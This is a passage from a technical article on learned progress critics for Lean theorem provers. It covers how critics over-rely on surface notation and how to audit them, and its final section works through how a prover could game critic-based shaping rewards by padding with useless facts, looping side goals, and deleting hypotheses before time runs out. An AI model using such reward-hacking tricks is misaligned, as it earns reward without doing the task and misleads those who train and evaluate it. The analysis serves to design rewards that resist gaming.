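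*LeanTutor* (2026), a mathematics tutor based on Lean, uses a simpler method to compare proof states, replacing each name with its position in the state's list of variables and hypotheses. If the numbering starts at 1, the hypothesis `h : x + y = 1` in the running example becomes `var5 : var1 + var2 = 1`. The same method could be used with a critic that reads text, though the critic would probably need training on states in this form. The method doesn't rename variables that appear only inside a formula, such as the n in "for every n". It also doesn't remove differences in order, since `x * y` becomes `var1 * var2` and `y * x` becomes `var2 * var1`.

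### When the critic is right to prefer familiar notation

This preference may be accurate, which is the main objection to calling it a mistake. If a prover succeeds more often with familiar notation, a good estimate of p, its chance of success, should also be higher for states that use that notation.

Some early critics explicitly depend on the prover. *GamePad* defines its critic relative to whatever model chooses the tactics, because a better model can prove the same state more easily. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), the training label for a state depends on whether the prover's own search succeeded. States from a failed search get 0, while a state n inferences from the end of a successful proof gets 0.99ⁿ. A state 50 inferences from the end gets about 0.6, but the same state would get 0 if awkward notation caused the search to fail. A critic trained on such labels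 should learn to take notation into account.

This defence holds only for the prover and the attempt budget for which the critic is meant to predict success. On the validation split of miniF2F-rw, DeepSeek's prover did an average of 7.3 points better on the original statements than on the rewritten ones with 8 attempts, but only 4.2 points better with 64. A critic that always lowered its estimate by 20 points for a rewritten statement would exaggerate a real effect, and would be wrong about the problems that the prover could solve only after a rewrite.

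The prover can reduce the effect by trying several forms of the same theorem. Olejniczak and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek's prover. With one attempt at each of eight rewrites, it solved 77.2% of the validation problems and 64.0% of the test problems, compared with 78.4% and 61.7% for eight attempts at the original. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about how the rewrites are sampled, this method becomes success-invariant as the number of rewrites and the attempts on each one grow, meaning that its chance of success no longer depends on which equivalent form it starts from. The form of the initial theorem would then be much less relevant to a critic's score.

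The same work uses familiarity directly as a substitute for the chance of success. For a theorem made up of tokens T₁, …, Tₗ, its *surprise* is

surprise(T) = −(1/l) Σ log p(Tᵢ | instructions, T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the prover, as a language model, assigns to the next token. A statement with common names and a typical form will tend to have a low surprise. The system generates rewrites, keeps the seven with the lowest surprise and tries to prove them along with the original. Every version of the system in the researchers' comparison of designs used this score, so it isn't clear how much the score itself helped.

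Using familiarity this way is fairly safe because the candidates are meant to be equivalent. A bad choice may waste attempts, but it doesn't replace the theorem with a harder one. But states in a proof search can differ mathematically. Deleting `h` from the running example leaves the notation familiar but makes the goal false. If another branch contains the original problem with x and y renamed to `q7` and `foo`, a familiarity score could rank the false goal above it, which an accurate estimate of p would never do.

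If progress means the remaining proof length, d, the defence of scoring familiar notation higher fails even for provable states. Consistently renaming the variables turns every proof of the old state into an equally long proof of the new one, as long as the new names are usable. So if a critic predicts three remaining steps before the renaming and eight afterwards, at least one prediction is wrong. Swapping the factors in x * y changes d by at most one, because one tactic can swap them back.

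LeanProgress could learn to predict fewer remaining steps for familiar notation, because its labels count the steps in ReProver's proofs. Suppose ReProver finds a three-step proof in familiar notation but only an eight-step proof after a renaming. The labels will be 3 and 8, although d is the same. If ReProver finds no proof after the renaming, that version won't appear in the training data. The critic could therefore reproduce its labels perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of notation on d.

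### A broken statement scored as one step from completion

George and colleagues published six examples of LeanProgress's predictions, which they present as successful. One is a school algebra problem in which (x − 9) / (x + 1) = 2. The answer is x = −11, but Lean had interpreted the statement incorrectly.

The printed state lists ℝ as an arbitrary type, so the symbol is a variable name and doesn't refer to the real numbers. Lean also inserted `sorryAx`, a placeholder for parts of an expression it can't interpret, in place of both the −1 in the condition x ≠ −1 and the conclusion. LeanProgress still predicted that one step remained.

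Since the claim to be proved is missing, there is no genuine proof for the critic to measure. The prediction would be right only if `sorry`, Lean's command for skipping a proof, counted as a final step. The prover's preferences can't justify the prediction either, because no prover could find a genuine proof from this state.

Familiar notation is one possible explanation. The state still contains ℝ, x, h₀ and a simple equation, so it looks like an exercise with a short proof. Renaming ℝ to α would make no difference to Lean, but it would make the state look less like ordinary algebra. Another possibility is that the model defaults to 1 when the input is strange. Every proof passes through a state with one step left, so 1 is a common label.

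Two of the other examples also contain `sorryAx`. LeanProgress predicted 10 remaining steps for the one about greatest common divisors and 2 for the one about powers. So it doesn't predict that every broken statement is almost finished, and the algebra problem is only one example. Software could avoid all three predictions by checking each state for `sorryAx` before running the critic.

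## How can over-reliance be measured?

The most direct test is to change how a state looks without changing its distance from a proof, and see whether the critic's score changes. Lean can check that the edit leaves the distance the same, so the test doesn't require knowing the true distance. No test of this kind seems to have been published for a critic in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Researchers usually measure how accurate a critic's predictions are or how much it helps a search, and a critic that relies on appearance can do well on both.

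### What the usual measurements show

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lack of a stable metric for critics made its own critic, trained on path pairs and sibling pairs, hard to improve. The paper does measure the critic's effect on search. Search guided by the critic found proofs with an average length of 4.44, compared with 1.66 without it. On miniF2F, 256 passes of ordinary search solved 59.4% of the problems, and the same number of passes solved 65.9% when the critic guided half of the passes. These results show that the critic was useful, but not what it was responding to. In MPS-Prover, choosing the shortest state also seemed to help a little, even though that rule uses no mathematics.

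LEVER uses a language model to sort the cost of proving a goal into one of seven bins, most of which span a factor of two. Jain and colleagues checked these estimates on 64 goals from problems that supplied none of the model's worked examples. They found that 34% of the cost predictions fell in the right bin and 75% within one bin of it, and that the predictions were too low by a factor of 1.53 on average. For proof length, 40% of predictions fell in the right bin and 89% within one bin of it, with no systematic bias.

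They also had the system attempt 162 goals six times each to measure how much the outcome varies when the goal stays the same. The natural logarithm of the cost had a standard deviation of 0.615, so a typical attempt differs from the goal's usual cost by a factor of about e^0.615, or 1.85. This variation limits the accuracy of any prediction. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, as LEVER assumes, even a critic that knew every goal's usual cost would pick the right factor-of-two bin only about 41% of the time. For length, whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.408, the limit is about 55%.

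The 34% is therefore better than it looks, although it is a rough figure because the 64 goals come from only eight problems. It also does not show whether the language model understood the goals or judged them by statement length. Scoring a state with the same critic before and after an edit avoids the problem of noisy outcomes, because it compares two of the critic's own scores.

### Why correlation is not enough

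A critic's scores can correlate strongly with text length without over-reliance, because the remaining work may itself correlate with length. Suppose a proof passes through states of 80, 60, 40 and 20 characters with 4, 3, 2 and 1 tactics left. One critic bases its predictions on the mathematics and predicts 4, 3, 2 and 1. Another divides the number of characters by 20 and makes the same predictions, so both critics' scores correlate perfectly with length. If a hypothesis in the third state is then given a new name that adds 20 characters, the first critic still predicts 2, while the second predicts 3.

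*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes Quarry, a prover for Rocq that relies on correlations between proof-state features and difficulty. A language model suggests several ways to split a theorem into lemmas, and Quarry has to choose which to try first. Running CoqHammer, an automated proof tool, can take 30 seconds per lemma, so Quarry instead uses a learned model to estimate whether CoqHammer would succeed. The model uses features of the lemma's proof state, such as the complexity of the definitions it mentions. Zhang and colleagues observe that difficulty correlates with these features in program verification. If they are right, even a perfect critic's scores would correlate with these features.

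A weak correlation between text length and a critic's scores doesn't rule out over-reliance on length. The critic might penalise long text when a state has several goals and reward it when there is only one, so that the two effects cancel out in the overall correlation.

### Editing one thing at a time

A test with paired edits has four steps:

1. Collect states from real searches, including dead ends, which a critic's training data often leave out.
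2. Make one edit to each state.
3. Use Lean to check what the edit did to the mathematics.
4. Score both versions and record the difference, ΔV = V(edited) − V(original).

A higher V means the critic predicts that the proof is closer to completion. If the critic predicts the number of steps left, V is the negative of that number, so ΔV = 1 means it predicts one fewer remaining step after the edit.

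The third step is where formal proofs have an advantage over ordinary text. Suppose the edit replaces the goal x * y ≤ 1 / 4 in the running example with 4 * (x * y) ≤ 1. Lean can confirm that each goal follows from the other:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (g : 4 * (x * y) ≤ 1) :
    x * y ≤ 1 / 4 := by linarith
example (x y : ℝ) (g : x * y ≤ 1 / 4) :
    4 * (x * y) ≤ 1 := by linarith
```

These two proofs deliberately leave out `h`. Any two true theorems imply each other, because a Lean proof of one need not use the other. If `h` were available, a certificate could contain the whole original proof and show nothing about how similar the two states are. Without `h`, neither inequality is true for all x and y, so each proof has to use the other inequality.

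Olejniczak and colleagues certified their rewritten theorems in a similar way. To show that a proof of the rewritten theorem gives a proof of the original, they derived each rewritten hypothesis from the original hypotheses and the original goal from the rewritten goal. They then did the same in the other direction. A fixed list of simplification tactics handled the easy derivations, and DeepSeek's prover had up to eight attempts at each of the others. An audit of a critic should also record how many tactics each certificate takes, since that number limits how much the two distances can differ.

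The published test most similar to this one is for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface cues, such as formatting, repetition or a confident tone, and leaves the other answer unchanged. It then measures how much the gap between the two scores changes and how often the other answer now scores higher. Several kinds of edit changed the gap a lot and reversed some of the rankings.

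Liu and colleagues have no equivalent of Lean's certificates, so they check their edits by comparing the text. A rewritten mathematical answer must share at least 85% of its tokens with the original and keep all its numbers. On Lean states, a check like this would accept some edits that change the mathematics and reject some that preserve it. If each symbol or name counts as one token, the opening state of the running example has 29 tokens. Changing ≤ to < keeps 97% of them, so the edit would pass, but the new goal is false when x = y = 1/2. Renaming x and y to `q7` and `foo` changes eight tokens and keeps only 72%, so the edit would fail, although the mathematics is the same.

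Their diagnostic also uses the absolute size of the change, which is enough to find sensitive examples. A test for over-reliance needs the sign as well, because an edit that removes information should lower the score, but a critic might raise it.

Another of their findings suggests repeating such tests whenever a critic gets more training. They used the measured sensitivity to give some training examples less weight. Ordinary training produced a reward model that scored 69.0% on a benchmark. The score fell to 66.4% when they measured sensitivity only once, before training, and rose to 73.1% when they kept measuring it during training. The examples that trigger a shortcut apparently change as the model learns.

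### What the score should do

For a critic that estimates d, the remaining proof length, these are the correct responses in the running example:

| Edit to the opening state | What Lean can confirm | Expected ΔV, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `h` to `sum_eq_one` | The same proof works after the renaming | 0 |
| Replace the goal with 4 * (x * y) ≤ 1 | One tactic leads each way | Between −1 and 1 |
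| Delete `hx` | The same proof works | About 0 |
| Delete `h` | The remaining goal is false | As low as the critic's scale allows |

Lean can confirm the last row by proving that a counterexample exists:

```
example : ¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, 0 < x → 0 < y →
    x * y ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  intro H
  have := H 1 1 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at this
```

Like `clear`, every tactic brings the proof at most one step closer, so ΔV can be at most 1. An edit that loses information should have a zero or negative ΔV unless it was a useful next step.

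Researchers could search the logs of past proof attempts for single tactics that lowered the critic's predicted number of remaining steps by more than one. In each case, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong, though surface features may not be the reason.

If a critic estimates p, a given prover's chance of finishing, the change in its estimate after an edit to the state should be compared with the measured change in that prover's success rate. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, defines suitable labels for tactics by letting the prover continue after the tactic for the rest of its budget, recording whether it reaches a verified proof, and repeating. An audit could do the same from both the original state and the edited one.

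The budget has to match the one that the critic's estimate refers to. If c of n attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a prover succeeds in 16 of 64 attempts before a renaming and 8 of 64 afterwards. For a single attempt, its success rate falls from 25% to 12.5%. For eight attempts, it falls from 91% to 68%. A critic that lowers its estimate by 24 points is right if it predicts success within eight attempts, and exaggerates if it predicts success in one.

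This comparison needs many pairs of states. For a single pair, with 64 attempts at each state and a success rate near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging over 200 pairs reduces it to about 0.6 points. That takes 25,600 attempts, which is practical with a small prover. Olejniczak and colleagues ran about 365,000 attempts in four to five days on one GPU, so at that rate 25,600 would take seven or eight hours.

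### A baseline that sees only the surface

Paired edits show how a critic responds to one change. A second test estimates how much of the critic's overall behaviour the surface features could explain. It fits a simple model to the critic's scores using only the number of goals, the length of the text, the number of hypotheses and how often each symbol occurs. The model should be able to combine features, as a set of decision trees can, or it will miss patterns such as a length penalty that applies only when there are several goals.

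The first thing to find out is how well this model reproduces the critic's scores on new theorems. The usual measure is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σ(V − V̂)² / Σ(V − V̄)²,

where V̂ is the simple model's prediction of the score V, and V̄ is the average score. A high R² means little until someone fits the same kind of model to the actual number of steps left. If surface features explain 30% of the variation in the steps and 35% of the variation in the scores, the critic is behaving much as an accurate one would. If they explain 30% of the steps and 80% of the scores, the critic deserves suspicion.

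The other measurement compares two models that predict the remaining steps, one from the surface features alone and one that also uses the critic's score. If the score raises R² from 30% to 32%, the critic adds almost no information beyond the surface features. If it raises R² to 60%, the critic has learned much more than those features, although it may still respond wrongly to some of them.

*GamePad* comes closest to this second measurement because it compared its networks with a classifier that used only simple features of the state. But it doesn't report how often the networks and the classifier made the same prediction, so it doesn't show how much of the networks' behaviour those features could explain.

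LeanProgress would be a good critic to compare with a surface-only baseline, since George and colleagues already have labelled test states. They trained each version of the predictor three times, and the accuracy of the version that reads only the state had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the surface-only model came within two or three points of the critic, a single training run wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

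The baseline can't replace the paired edits. It might fail to reproduce a critic that depends heavily on a feature nobody measured, such as particular variable names. If it does reproduce a critic well, the critic may still have computed something mathematical that correlates with the surface features in the test data, and only an edit can distinguish this from reliance on the features themselves.

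### A worked audit with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Suppose a critic predicts 3.0 remaining steps for the opening state of the running example. Renaming `h` to `sum_eq_one` raises the prediction to 3.6, so ΔV is −0.6 when it should be zero. One state might be unrepresentative, so the auditors take 400 states from 400 different theorems and rename one hypothesis in each, once to a name of the same length and once to a longer one. They also find 150 states in which they can delete either a hypothesis that the proof needs or one of similar length that it doesn't.

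Before looking at the scores, they decide to ignore any average change smaller than a quarter of a step. The results are:

| Edit | States | Expected ΔV | Average ΔV | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name of the same length | 400 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| Longer name | 400 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.70 to −0.30 |
| Delete an unneeded hypothesis | 150 | About 0 | +0.70 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| Delete a needed hypothesis | 150 | Far below 0 | +0.60 | 0.36 to 0.84 |

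The intervals come from the spread of the individual changes. For the longer names, the standard deviation is 2.0 steps, so the standard error of the average is 2.0 / √400 = 0.10. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

The critic passes the first test because its interval lies entirely within a quarter of a step of zero, but fails the second because its interval there lies entirely outside that range. If either interval had crossed the boundary, the auditors would have needed more states.

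The failure could be due to the length of the new names or to their unusual wording. To find out which, the auditors could replace `sum_eq_one` with a meaningless name of the same length, such as `qxv_rk_pwz`. If the score stays about the same, length is the likely cause. They could also shorten names in states where they are already long, which should raise the score if long names lower it.

The deletions give clearer evidence of over-reliance. Removing a needed hypothesis makes the goal unprovable, yet the critic's score rises almost as much as when an unneeded hypothesis is removed. There is therefore no sign that the critic distinguishes needed hypotheses from unneeded ones. It seems to reward the shorter state or the smaller number of hypotheses.

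Longer names might be harmless if the state the critic ranks first usually leads by several steps. To check, the auditors return to the searches and give a hypothesis in the top-ranked state a longer name. Suppose this puts another state first, and so changes the search's next move, in 36 of the 400 searches (9%, with an interval of about 6% to 12%). When the new name is the same length as the old one, this happens in only 8 searches.

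These intervals assume that the 400 states come from 400 different theorems. States from the same proof resemble each other, which is why *GamePad* kept all the states of a lemma together when it split its data. Its 83,478 states came from 1,602 lemmas, about 52 per lemma. If the auditors had instead taken ten states from each of 40 theorems, and the changes within a theorem had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. The interval for longer names would then widen to between −0.96 and −0.04, and the same average would no longer support a verdict.

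The auditors should also try their method on a scorer with a known fault. An easy one, based on the reward that Ji and colleagues tested, is V = −(number of open goals), which wrongly falls when `constructor` splits the conjunction in the running example. If the audit doesn't flag this scorer, it isn't sensitive enough to clear any other.

Now suppose the critic had predicted the prover's chance of finishing within eight attempts. Lengthening the names lowers its estimate by 10 percentage points on average (standard error 1.0) and lowers the prover's measured success rate by 4 points (standard error 1.5). The critic correctly predicts that longer names make this prover less likely to succeed, but its estimate falls 6 points too far. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that excess is √(1.0² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 9.5 points.

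## How could a prover raise its reward without getting closer to a proof?

A prover trained on a critic's scores for unfinished proofs can earn reward for progress it hasn't made, because Lean's kernel doesn't check those scores. The prover can't fake a finished proof, because the kernel rejects invalid ones. Which tricks raise the reward depends on the critic's errors and on the formula that turns its scores into rewards.

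No one appears to have published a case of a Lean prover learning such a trick from a progress critic. The claims about what a prover would do under each rule therefore come from calculations with hypothetical critics, not from observation.

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with one tactic between each state and the next, and ends when the proof is complete or the budget runs out. The critic gives each state s a score Φ(s), which is higher for states that look closer to a proof. The prover earns a success reward of 1 for a complete proof and a shaping reward for each tactic. Training adjusts the prover to increase the expected total of these rewards, with a reward that arrives t tactics later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1.

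| Payment for a tactic that leads from s to s′ | Total shaping reward | What raises the total without progress |
|---|---|---|
| The raw score, Φ(s′) | The sum of all the scores | Staying in good-looking states |
| Increases only, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | The sum of all the rises | Lowering the score and raising it again |
| The difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | Ending in a good-looking state |
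| The difference, with Φ(s_T) set to 0 | −Φ(s₀) | Nothing |

### Staying in a good-looking state

Suppose the critic estimates the chance of finishing and gives 0.8 to a state that is one tactic from a finished proof. Under the raw-score rule, the prover could add ten useless facts, such as 0 ≤ (x − 1)² and 0 ≤ (x − 2)². If the score stays at 0.8, these ten tactics earn 8, and the prover can still finish afterwards. Discounting limits the gain but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9, stalling forever earns 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, far more than the success reward.

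*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) reports similar padding in a model that solved problems in ordinary mathematical language. One of its remedies subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step earns min(Φ − η, 0) and padding earns nothing. Cosmetic edits can still raise the reward. With a threshold of 0.7, the prover loses 0.2 per tactic while the state scores 0.5, and it can avoid this penalty by deleting hypotheses until the score passes 0.7.

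Negative scores reverse the incentive. If Φ is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, an accurate critic gives −2, −1 and 0 after the three tactics in the running example. The finished proof then earns −3 + 1 = −2 in total. A prover that can stop at any time does better by stopping immediately, which earns 0.

### Going round in circles

Rewarding only increases removes the reward for standing still but creates one for going back and forth. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate this with a simulated bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. The slides also cite a real experiment from 1998, in which a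 simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point because its designers rewarded driving towards the goal and did not penalise driving away.

A prover could do the same with side goals. The goal-count formula that Ji and colleagues tested rewards a tactic according to the share of open goals it removes, and charges nothing for new ones. Suppose the prover states `True`, which needs no argument, as a side goal and then proves it:

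| Tactic | Open goals | Goal-count formula | Change in minus the goal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| State `True` as a side goal | 1 → 2 | max(0, 1 − 2/1) = 0 | −1 |
| Prove it | 2 → 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | +1 |
| Whole lap | 1 → 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The original goal hasn't changed, but the prover has earned 0.5. Repeating this twenty times earns 10, ten times the success reward. NanoProof's check for repeated goals wouldn't stop this, because each repetition adds another copy of `True` to the hypotheses. If the reward is instead the decrease in the number of goals, the prover loses 1 when it opens the side goal and gets 1 back when it closes it.

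Ji and colleagues give this reward only for successful proofs, so a prover would still have to finish the proof after looping. In the running example, one pass through the loop would raise the sum of the individual rewards from 1 to 1.5 but lower their average from 0.33 to 0.30, so looping increases the total reward only if it is calculated as a sum.

Under the increases-only rule, a prover can earn reward repeatedly by making and undoing any reversible edit that changes a learned critic's score, even if the critic doesn't count goals. For example, if a critic scores states only by length, with Φ = 1 − L/100 for a state of L characters, renaming `h` to `sum_eq_one` lowers the score by 0.09 without a penalty, and renaming it back earns 0.09.

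The designer could stop the loops by rewarding each new best score only once per attempt. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts get the most reward. For example, deleting every hypothesis would set a new best score with the length-based critic.

### Why the differences cancel

The difference rule charges the prover for falls as well as paying for rises. For an attempt with three tactics, the discounted payments are

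[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general version for an attempt of any length:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

This sum telescopes, meaning the middle terms cancel. The prover can't change the opening state, so only the final state and the length of the attempt affect the total.

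With discounting, a single loop of opening and closing a side goal can still give a positive shaping reward. Let Φ be minus the goal count and γ = 0.9. Starting from one goal, opening the side goal gives 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and closing it gives 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The loop's discounted total is −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19. But if the prover then finishes the proof in one tactic, the final shaping reward of 1 is discounted to 0.81 because it comes two tactics later, so the total is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1. Finishing without the loop also gives a shaping reward of 1, and the success reward arrives sooner. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise says that individual steps round a loop may earn a positive reward, but looping can't raise the total.

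### Tidying up before time runs out

Under the difference rule, if an attempt ends unfinished and the software keeps the critic's score for the last state, the prover can raise its reward by making that state look good to the critic.

Suppose the prover has three tactics for the running example, the critic again uses Φ = 1 − L/100, and there is no discounting. The opening state has 55 characters and scores 0.45. The first two tactics of the usual proof lengthen it to 76 characters, which lowers the score to 0.24. One tactic remains. These are the total rewards for three possible last moves, including the success reward:

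| Last tactic | Characters at the end | Final score | Total if the final score counts | Total if it is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nlinarith` with the right square | 0 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| `nlinarith` with a useless hint, which fails | 76 | 0.24 | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| Delete all four facts | 28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | −0.45 |

If the final score counts toward the reward, deleting the facts earns 0.48 more than trying to finish the proof and failing. Trying then earns more on average only if the prover finds the right square more than 27% of the time. If the final score is 0, deleting the facts earns the same as a failed attempt, so any chance of success makes it worth trying to finish.

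A critic whose score depends mainly on the goal rewards a different last move. The tactic `generalize x * (1 - x) = s` shortens the goal from 21 characters to 11 and makes it false. Discarding information normally risks ruining the proof, but a prover on its last tactic gives up only one more try at finishing.

Grześ treats any state in which an attempt stops as a final state, even if the attempt stopped because it reached a step limit. In his example, an attempt can end in two ways. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The first looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, because 1,000γ is more than 100 + 10γ.

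Many language-model provers receive one reward for the whole attempt. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under this kind of training, the differences between successive scores add up to the score of the final response, if the bare question scores zero. For a prover, that would be a bonus for how the last state looks.

Some designers deliberately keep the final progress score in the reward. *Tev* (2026) describes a reward for software agents that adds λΦ(s_T) to the reward for passing a task, where λ is the weight on the progress score. Φ is at most 1, so a run that passes earns 1 + λ, and no failed run can earn as much. But training is based on average reward, and a risky strategy that sometimes succeeds can average less than a safe one that never does. With λ = 0.5, suppose one prover finishes 20% of its proofs and otherwise ends in states that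 score 0.1. It earns 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.34 on average. Another prover never finishes a proof but always ends in a state that scores 0.9, so it earns 0.45.

### The rule that leaves the best policy unchanged

Setting the final score to zero closes this loophole. Every attempt at a theorem then receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), so the attempts' total rewards differ only in the success reward.

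*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any function Φ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a prover are tactics. The converse, according to Bahrpeyma, is that no other reward based on single steps preserves the best policies in every environment, apart from simple rescalings of the original reward.

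To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the largest expected reward the prover can earn after using tactic a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every tactic available in s loses the same amount, so the best tactic stays the same. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues proved this for discounted tasks that continue indefinitely, where the final term shrinks to zero. Attempts that stop also need a final score of zero, a condition Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each shaping reward subtracts the score the previous one added, but no reward follows the last state to subtract its score.

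The software has to replace the critic's score with zero whenever an attempt ends, whether it succeeds or fails. A learned critic won't do this by itself, since it should give its highest score to a finished proof. A state that ends one attempt can keep its usual score if it comes up in the middle of another.

The guarantee also depends on some less obvious conditions:

- **The discount factors must match.** *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this requirement. Suppose training uses γ = 0.9 but the software pays plain differences, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A state's score then enters the total with one weight and leaves it a tactic later with 0.9 times that weight. The prover keeps a tenth of the score, which is a small version of the raw-score rule.
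- **The critic should stay fixed during training.** *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends this because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. Bahrpeyma describes an extension that allows changes, provided that each score comes from the version of the critic in use when the prover reached that state. Updating only one of the two scores in a stored payment breaks the cancellation.
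- **Φ must not depend on what the prover does later.** It may depend on earlier tactics, as in the version of LeanProgress that reads them.

The last condition is easy to overlook because any series of rewards can be written as differences in potential once the attempt is over. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* constructs such a potential for its tactic rewards by starting from zero at the end of an attempt and working backwards. The same construction would work for the side-goal loop, but the opening state's potential would then be minus the total reward the prover went on to earn, which the prover can change. The paper accordingly presents the potential as an interpretation of its rewards and claims no formal guarantee.

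### What the safe rule costs

If the final potential is zero, an attempt that nearly succeeds earns the same total reward as one that achieves nothing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes this and therefore keeps final potentials nonzero, which gives up the guarantee but may speed up learning.

For provers, the safe rule can remove the critic's entire benefit. A common training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same theorem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Under the safe rule, every attempt in the group gets the same shaping total, so the comparison cancels it out and the critic has no effect on training. The safe rule can help only if training credits individual tactics separately.

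The theorem also doesn't cover what a prover will learn in a limited amount of training. For some simple learning algorithms, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. An accurate critic would therefore give the prover a head start, while a critic that overrates short states would give it wrong initial estimates that it would have to correct through experience.

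The reward for the last step can also be misleading. If Φ is minus the goal count and an attempt runs out of time with four open goals, the final step earns 0 − (−4) = 4. This only offsets earlier changes in Φ, but a learner that gives too much weight to immediate rewards might learn to favor stopping. *Reward Machines* (2020) has a similar example, in which an agent receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration because that ends the task.

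### How training would find these tricks

Training samples many attempts and makes the tactics in the higher-reward ones more likely. If the prover occasionally uses a trick by chance and it raises the reward, the trick becomes more common. This can happen even if the prover has no information about the critic.

A prover could raise its reward without making progress by using legal, easy tactics that it already uses. People use `clear`, `generalize` and `have` for good reasons, so the training proofs contain them. Provers also produce useless steps even when they aren't rewarded for them. In one example from *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a model trained without tactic rewards ended a failed proof with nine repetitions of `assumption`, none of which could help.

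Suppose a prover makes 24 attempts at the running example under the difference rule, with the final score included. All of them fail after the first two tactics, but two end by deleting the four facts. Those two earn 0.27 each, and the other 22 earn −0.21 each. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the two attempts a training weight of about +3.3 and the others −0.3. The weights would be the same if deleting the facts had earned only 0.001 more than the other attempts did, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gain.

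On a theorem the prover can't yet prove, this would be all it could learn. The training algorithm Ji and colleagues used avoids the problem by using only theorems on which some attempts succeed and others fail.

### What holds the tricks back

A larger success reward helps only where the prover sometimes succeeds. If one of the 24 attempts finds the proof, a success reward of 1 still leaves the two attempts that deleted facts above the group's average reward, so training encourages them. With a success reward of 10, they fall just below the average. The larger reward also lowers the chance of success needed to make trying to finish worthwhile at the last tactic, from 27% to 4.5%.

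*Cliff* (2026), which describes a way to reward reasoning up to its first mistake, calculates how small the partial reward must be. Correct answers are about 30% as long as the longest attempts, so a correct answer always earns more in total if each valid step in a failed attempt gets less than 30% of the credit for a step in a correct one. The share must be close to zero to stop failed attempts from gaining anything by adding valid steps, and the main experiments use zero. The paper notes that extra steps are a trick only if they are padding, since the method is meant to reward real progress before a mistake.

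A limit on the number of tactics caps the reward from loops, but looping still raises the total. With 100 tactics and no discounting, a prover could do 48 laps of the side-goal loop, gain 24, and still have enough tactics left for the three-tactic proof. A limit may make the cut-off trick worse, because more attempts end unfinished. A penalty for each tactic works better against loops. Each lap takes two tactics and adds 0.5, so with any penalty above 0.25 per tactic, a lap reduces the total reward. AlphaProof's return subtracts one point per tactic.

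Discounting has a similar effect, but it also shrinks the reward for long proofs. With γ = 0.9, looping forever under the goal-count formula is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.4. If the prover is one tactic from a proof, finishing is better when the success reward is above 1.4, since closing the last goal also earns 1. If the proof is twenty tactics away and the other tactics earn nothing, the success reward has to exceed 16.

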